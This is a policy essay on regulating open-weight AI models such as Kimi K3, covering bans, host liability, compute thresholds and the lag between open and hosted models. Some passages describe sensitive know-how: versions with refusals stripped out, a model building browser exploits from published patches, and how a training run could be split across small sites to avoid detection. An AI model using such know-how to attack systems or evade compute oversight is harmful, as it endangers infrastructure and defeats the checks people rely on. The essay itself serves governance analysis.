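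The civilian order is narrower. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued the order, which also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek and allows exceptions. It doesn't cover national security systems. Since it names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, it doesn't stop a civilian agency from using K3. It doesn't restrict personal use, and products from other suppliers will be hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

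According to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine, one reason the department gave was that sensitive information might reach China. That worry makes sense for DeepSeek's own online service, but an agency that runs the weights on its own servers has more reason to worry about hidden flaws in the model.

Congress may go further. The No Adversarial AI Act, which MeriTalk describes, would keep AI made by companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party out of federal agencies. Zhou describes two newer proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would also bar agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. The Senate's defence bill names Moonshot, Alibaba and others, and covers "derivative models", which owe a substantial part of their weights or training to a restricted model. That definition would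 make it harder to escape the ban by fine-tuning K3 and giving it an American name. The definition would be much harder to apply to a model trained from scratch partly on K3's answers, because nobody can tell from the weights how much those answers contributed.

**Entity List designation.** Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The following month, talks about listing Moonshot were only preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. In November the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but it did so because they might divert chips (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

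Being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List can badly damage a company that depends on imported chips, but it seems to have little effect on the models the company publishes. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu, for allegedly helping China's military. Z.ai kept publishing models, and Hugging Face, an American company, used one of them after the July break-in.

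But some businesses will avoid a listed developer even when the law lets them use its models. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, tells clients to check for Entity List restrictions before deploying a model. Official warnings influence the same cautious companies. Zhou also expects firms that sell to the government to use fewer Chinese models overall, presumably because it is expensive to keep a separate version of each product for federal customers. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that this pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban.

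### Making possession a crime

Legislators can also target the person who has a model's file. Britain has done this for AI tools that produce sexual images of children. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating such images, or possessing or supplying one, in England and Wales. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

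People who received the tool without asking for it have a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. So do people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The accused has to prove either defence. An internet company that stores a user's file is not liable if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April, but section 72 was still not in force in late July.

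The words "made or adapted" limit the offence to tools with a criminal purpose. Possessing an ordinary image model is not an offence, even if it could produce an illegal picture, because its developer didn't make it for that. If someone fine-tunes the model on abuse images, the new file is illegal, and so is knowingly keeping a copy. Parliament could ban such a file without weighing its benefits, because ordinary users have no legitimate need for it. The same Act bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

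K3 is different because the same ability helps people attack networks and repair them. A law could ban K3 by name, but this would criminalise its lawful users and would not cover the next model. The law could instead depend on what the owner intends to do, as Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 already does for hacking tools. Under that Act, it is a crime to obtain a tool in order to commit a hacking offence, but a security tester may own the same program. This protects honest users, but prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult without messages or other evidence of a plan.

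A version of K3 that someone has modified to remove its refusals falls in between. Criminals would want it, but so would people paid to test systems with the owner's permission. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that commercial services regularly refuse such work, and that running open weights locally is the only way to do it reliably. A ban on every version without refusals would therefore take tools away from defenders. An offence limited to versions trained for a particular crime, such as designing a virus to spread faster, would take away far fewer of them.

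In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, and a deliberate violation could have brought up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek might count as importing it. The bill, which never became law, would have treated a harmless translation model the same as one that helps to build weapons, because the ban depended on where a model came from rather than what it could do.

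Police would also struggle to enforce a possession offence by itself. They can't see what is on a private drive, so they would mostly find the model while searching a suspect's computer for something else.

### Regulating use

A use-based rule forbids a harmful act whatever tool is used. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 (Steptoe, 2026), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 (Steptoe, 2026), would let victims sue people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes. Neither depends on who developed the model or whether its weights are public, so a new release doesn't make them out of date.

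Authorities usually enforce these rules after the harm has occurred. That is tolerable for fraud or a fake photograph, where a victim can get compensation and the punishment may deter others, but it is a poor response to an engineered pandemic.

To prevent more harm, a law can also place duties on companies that could stop the user. *Responsibility follows control*, an article on dri.es by the founder of the free website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. It compares this to the rules on cars. Manufacturers have to meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The government can regulate all three without deciding which one is responsible for the whole danger.

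Suppose a developer publishes a programming model. A second company modifies it to answer any question about hacking and offers it to security testers. A hosting company runs the modified version, and one of its customers uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital traces the attack and complains to the host, which does nothing for two weeks. In that time the customer attacks nine more hospitals. Each of the ten loses $2 million.

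The customer is responsible for all $20 million and should go to prison, but probably can't pay. The host couldn't reasonably have prevented the first attack, but it could have closed the account after the complaint, so it should be liable for the other nine, or $18 million. The company that modified the model may share the blame if it took no care over who got the model. The developer's liability depends mostly on what it did before publication. If it tested a version without refusals and found that existing tools were just as good for attacking hospitals, it is hard to see what it did wrong. If it skipped the test, the hospitals have a better argument, but they would still have to show that the attacks wouldn't have succeeded without the model.

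The outcome of the claim against the developer is uncertain. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases an open-weight model that later enables a large attack. A judgment against a foreign developer might also be worth little. The host is a better target because it is nearby, has money and could have acted in time.

If the hacker had used a private copy, there would have been no host to sue. A business that runs its own copy has a host's freedom but also takes on a host's duties. Cooley warns that it must handle security and monitoring itself, and may have no supplier who has agreed to cover its losses.

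The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have required a host to guarantee a Chinese model's security even if the host did nothing wrong. Nobody can inspect weights well enough to give that guarantee honestly, so most hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models. They could have switched to equally capable American models without new duties, although a criminal could misuse those just as easily. If the aim is safety, it makes more sense to base a host's duties on what a model can do than on where it was made. Just Security suggests making access to the American market depend on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The results could also determine which models a host must watch most closely.

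### Whether the dangerous users would notice

Dario Amodei objected that a ban on Chinese models would bind legitimate American businesses and miss the likely attackers. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that safeguards on hosted models "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". This argument holds for foreign governments and for criminals with enough hardware of their own. Tom's Hardware notes that companies run Chinese models on private servers to protect their data, and the same privacy is just as useful to a criminal.

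The objection is less convincing about ordinary criminals, who often use whatever is cheap and easy. Someone who would pay a few dollars to misuse K3 through a host may not pay $52,000 a month to run it alone. But if American hosts were banned from offering K3, that person could use Moonshot's own service or a host in a third country, and American police would find it much harder to get records of the requests. A ban could therefore prevent less misuse than letting American hosts offer K3 and requiring them to identify large customers, keep logs and act on complaints.

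A ban on hosting could also reduce the developer's income. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with the company, so it would lose whatever American hosts would have paid and might have less to spend on its next model. But a developer that doesn't charge hosts would lose only users, and one with support from its government might be little affected. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a ban would slow the next release.

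These rules are probably most useful to prosecutors. Suppose the police search a suspect's computer and find a model trained to break into hospital networks, along with messages about which hospital to attack. If obtaining such a model for that purpose is a crime, prosecutors can charge the suspect before anyone gets hurt. A host's logs can also connect an attack to a paying customer. Neither the possession evidence nor the logs help against someone the police never suspect.

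### What the rules would cost

Rules that discourage people from keeping private copies of a model do the most harm to privacy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for legally privileged material and other data that must stay on its premises. If such users had to use a host that kept logs, their confidential information would be stored on another company's servers, where hackers could steal it and courts could demand it. Police enforcing a broad ban on possession would also need to search many more computers, most of them belonging to people who had done nothing harmful. A rule for hosts avoids those searches, and lawmakers could limit logging to requests that look dangerous and require hosts to delete the logs after a few months.

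Researchers need their own copies of a model for much the same reason as security testers. They can't examine how fine-tuning affects its safeguards if they can only use it through someone else's service. The Pentagon's ban and the China FIREWALL Act both make exceptions for some research. Section 72 has no separate defence for academics, who would have to show that they were working to prevent or investigate crime. That requirement is reasonable for a tool made to produce abuse images, but a similar rule for general models would discourage the people most likely to find flaws in them.

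Restrictions on using a published model mainly cost small firms money. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on salaries for more than two dozen employees. Li reports that it cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth by moving to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Li's magazine has an obvious interest in the story, but the start-up's founder gave the account to the American broadcaster NPR. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which stands to profit, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie.

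A ban would hurt such firms less if American open-weight models were as good as the banned ones. In July, Axios described powerful American alternatives as limited at best. Reflection AI, an American start-up, has since released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Zhou describes as fairly efficient for programming. A firm that switches models still has to test its product again, and a small firm has fewer people to do the testing.

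Duties on hosts also favour large companies, because checking customers and answering complaints costs a host with 20 customers far more per customer than one with 20,000. Lawmakers could exempt small hosts from audits and regular reports, but it would be safer to keep the identity checks and the duty to act on complaints for every host of a dangerous model. Otherwise, people who wanted to misuse a model would look for an exempt host.

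## Self-improvement that starts from a published model

A ban on self-improvement, such as the one Representative Casar wants, would be easiest to enforce against a few large companies. It would be much harder to enforce if people could download a model good enough to do AI research and use it to build its successor. Whether the ban could still be enforced would then depend on how good published models are at research and how many chips a small group needs to use them.

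The best published model may be close to good enough for self-improvement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around the start of September. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August so, judging by benchmark scores alone, a downloaded model should now be able to do a good deal of AI research.

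Scores probably overstate this, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs. The best hosted models did well on clearly defined work such as coding, but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined work. The test is weak evidence about what people can download now, because each model had only one attempt per task and the test predates K3.1 Pro.

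### Running, fine-tuning and training a successor

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and 24 H100 chips can hold it. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, they could in theory produce

24 × 4 × 10^14 ÷ (2 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 46,000 tokens a second

Real systems lose much of this speed to moving data around, but even at a tenth of it, the 24 chips would produce about 400 million tokens a day. If a researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, that is 800 working days of research every day, provided the model can do the work. Someone with no chips could rent K3.1 Pro from Moonshot for $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A working day would then cost at most $5, so research labour is the cheap part of a small project.

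Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 18 hours on the same 24 chips at full efficiency. This assumes the group trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adjusting all 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 560 H100s.

Training a new model from scratch takes far more. The table assumes that chips rent for $3 an hour.

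| Activity | Operations | Chips and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running K3 | 2 × 10^11 per token | 24 H100s for as long as it runs | $52,000 a month |
| Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 24 H100s for 18 hours | $1,300 |
| Training a new model | 10^25 | 750 H100s for a year | $20 million |

A group that starts from published weights can skip the work in the most expensive row for a while. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best hosted models when Moonshot published it, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own release. The two releases were 100 days apart, so further training gave the model 131 days' worth of frontier progress in that time. Moonshot has more chips, data and staff than nearly anyone who downloads its models, so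 others would probably achieve less, but the example shows how much further training may improve an existing model.

### What a year on 750 chips buys

The November 2026 chip rule applies from about 750 H100s, which perform about 10^25 operations in a year at 40% of their rated speed. By the usual formula, that is enough to train a model with as many active parameters as K3 on 16 trillion tokens. Most groups would have needed much more computation than that to train a frontier model in 2026. Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations, but Anthropic has methods that outsiders don't.

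Better methods will make up the difference, but estimates of how soon vary. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, work that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. At threefold a year, the wait is about two years. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, for a wait of two and a half years. This rate probably understates the decline, because it leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training.

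All three estimates assume that someone keeps finding better methods and that outsiders learn them. A ban on self-improvement at the leading companies would slow this progress, because those companies do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power. The ban would therefore hold back small groups even if officials never found them, because the groups would have fewer new methods to copy and, if the ban covered the companies that publish weights, fewer strong models to start from.

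How far a small group could get on its own depends on whether software can keep improving without more chips. If the returns to research effort stay above 1 with a fixed supply of chips, a project with 750 chips would also accelerate, and a ban on the large companies would only delay this. If useful experiments have to grow along with the models, such a project would stall long before a company with hundreds of thousands of chips would. Nobody has settled this, but the second possibility seems more likely for a group that small. In that case, a ban could be reasonably effective at preventing large jumps in ability, though many people would still make modest improvements to published models.

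The distribution of chips would also make a ban easier to enforce. About 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If those two governments agreed on a ban, they could therefore cover most of the computing, but new capacity is doubling every nine months, so the amount outside the ban would grow too.

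### Training spread over many small sites

A group that wanted to exceed 10^25 operations without attracting attention could try to divide the training among several places. This is difficult because the chips in a training run normally exchange corrections to the weights after every step, and a step takes only a few seconds. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, each exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

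The usual solution is to exchange corrections less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later projects also compressed what they sent. But the method is harder to use with larger models. Sending all of K3's weights at 16 bits, or 5.6 terabytes, would take more than 12 hours over the same connection.

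Volunteers and start-ups have since trained real models this way. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using chips on three continents. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, was probably the largest run over the open internet up to then. It had 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

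This is about a twentieth of 10^25 operations, and 750 H100s in one building could do it in under three weeks. But Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would bring them to 10^25 in spring 2027, although growth from such a small base may not last.

None of these projects shows whether a run could stay secret, because their organisers advertised them and recruited participants in public. A secret project would have to pay for every site and trust everyone who worked there. But an inspector visiting one site would see only an ordinary small cluster.

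A project of 10^25 operations has little need to spread out. Its 750 chips would draw about 1.1 megawatts, roughly as much as a small factory, and would not stand out in a satellite photograph. Spreading out starts to matter at ten or a hundred times that size. For 10^27 operations in a year, a group would need 75,000 H100s, or 100 sites of 750 chips each, at a rental cost of $2 billion. Very few organisations could pay that, and chip sellers would notice most of them. Officials are therefore more likely to find a hidden project through its purchases than by looking for its buildings.

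### How far published models lag behind hosted ones

If a ban can't stop people from building on published models, it matters how long the rest of the world has to prepare before those models reach a dangerous ability. Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day a model's weights came out to the first day that a publicly available hosted model had the same score. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because the lag increases by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

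The lag in hacking ability looks longer. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best hosted models of March and April. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while the leading hosted models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The comparison was also made before K3.1 Pro's weights were released, so the two lags describe different models as well as different skills.

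The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that test a single skill, but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain the difference. The three-month figure could therefore make published models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice.

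The lag helps defenders only once they can use the stronger model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. This seems a good use of about five months, although the vulnerability count comes from Anthropic, which ran the programme. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own research, the lag would have been just as long, but nobody outside the company would have been safer.

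After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Publishing the fix can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as well as find flaws sooner.

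### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Some researchers conclude that governments should put most of their effort into withstanding harm and much less into keeping models from spreading. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, however capable the tools are.

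Narayanan and Kapoor object to controlling the spread of models partly because control would get harder every year as training became cheaper. They also think it would make society more fragile. If safety depends on a few companies restricting access to their models, one theft or leak defeats the policy, and defenders who never had access to the models will be unprepared. They would put defences at the points an attack has to pass through, such as an email filter, which can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or any model wrote it.

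Helen Toner proposed something similar in 2025 but gave the lag a larger role. She called the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wanted governments to start preparing as soon as the ability appeared. On this view, a restriction can still be worthwhile if it lengthens the buffer, but it can't replace preparation.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor claimed. Doctors and lawyers, for example, had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article. They agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments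 should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

That agreement limits the case for resilience considerably. Resilience works when defenders have time to learn from early, smaller harms. If self-improvement made AI progress ten times faster, a three-month lag would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and defenders would have to prepare for models very different from any they had seen. Defenders could use the new models too, but a hospital or a water company would not install updates ten times faster.

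People disagree about whether defenders are keeping up even now. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both). Delangue is probably right about large online services with security teams, and Papadatos about organisations that run old software and have no one to replace it.

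Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, had argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and there was little public evidence of much harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a run of serious software flaws in October, Lambert (2026) mostly kept to that view, but he was more nervous about it and thought "fine" might understate the coming turbulence. He kept to it partly because an attacker needs more than a flaw. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, someone would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

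### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The most serious of the October flaws were two in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Together known as PHP2Shell, they let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, providing a rare test of how well fast defence works.

The defence mostly succeeded. Nine days later, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported large-scale attacks. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reported that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fixes. These outages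 did real harm, but little compared with losing control of the servers.

The timing was partly luck. The flaws were more than a decade old, and researchers had noticed some of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them then because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks and reported them. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development, admitted it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. The foundation asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for more security work. If a criminal group had used AI to build such attacks first, the two-year delay could have been disastrous.

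Sources disagree about whether attacks began before the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. If that record is right, secrecy had already failed. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes the early reports of attacks, which the software company Chainguard had given as its reason for shipping fixes ahead of the agreed date. Either way, many website operators spent 21 October working out whether they used PHP and how to tell whether the fix had worked.

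The episode supports the case for resilience in software, where one team can write a fix and millions of people can install it within days. It is weaker evidence about published models, because the researchers who reported the flaws used hosted models from OpenAI and Google. Defenders had better tools than an attacker with a downloaded model, and that advantage would shrink if published models lagged less far behind hosted ones.

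### Defences that take years

Disease is the clearest case in which defenders cannot catch up that quickly. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days. The United States authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after trials and the first stages of mass production, so an AI system that designed it instantly would have shortened the process by only about two days. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones.

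Governments and companies can shorten the other steps. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants a new vaccine ready for first use within 100 days after a virus is identified. Even if it succeeds, most people would wait much longer for a dose. An engineered virus that spread as fast as COVID-19 would be in most countries before the first dose was ready.

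Other defences work against diseases that nobody has seen yet. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers' orders. Chan and colleagues also recommend public funding for better medical countermeasures. But it takes years to refit buildings and expand factories, so most of this would have to be in place before anyone published a model that could help design such a virus. At today's lag, a government that waited until a hosted model had that ability might have only three months before people could download an equally capable one. In biology, therefore, resilience can't yet replace restrictions on publication, and a government that relies on restrictions needs to build these defences while the restrictions delay publication.
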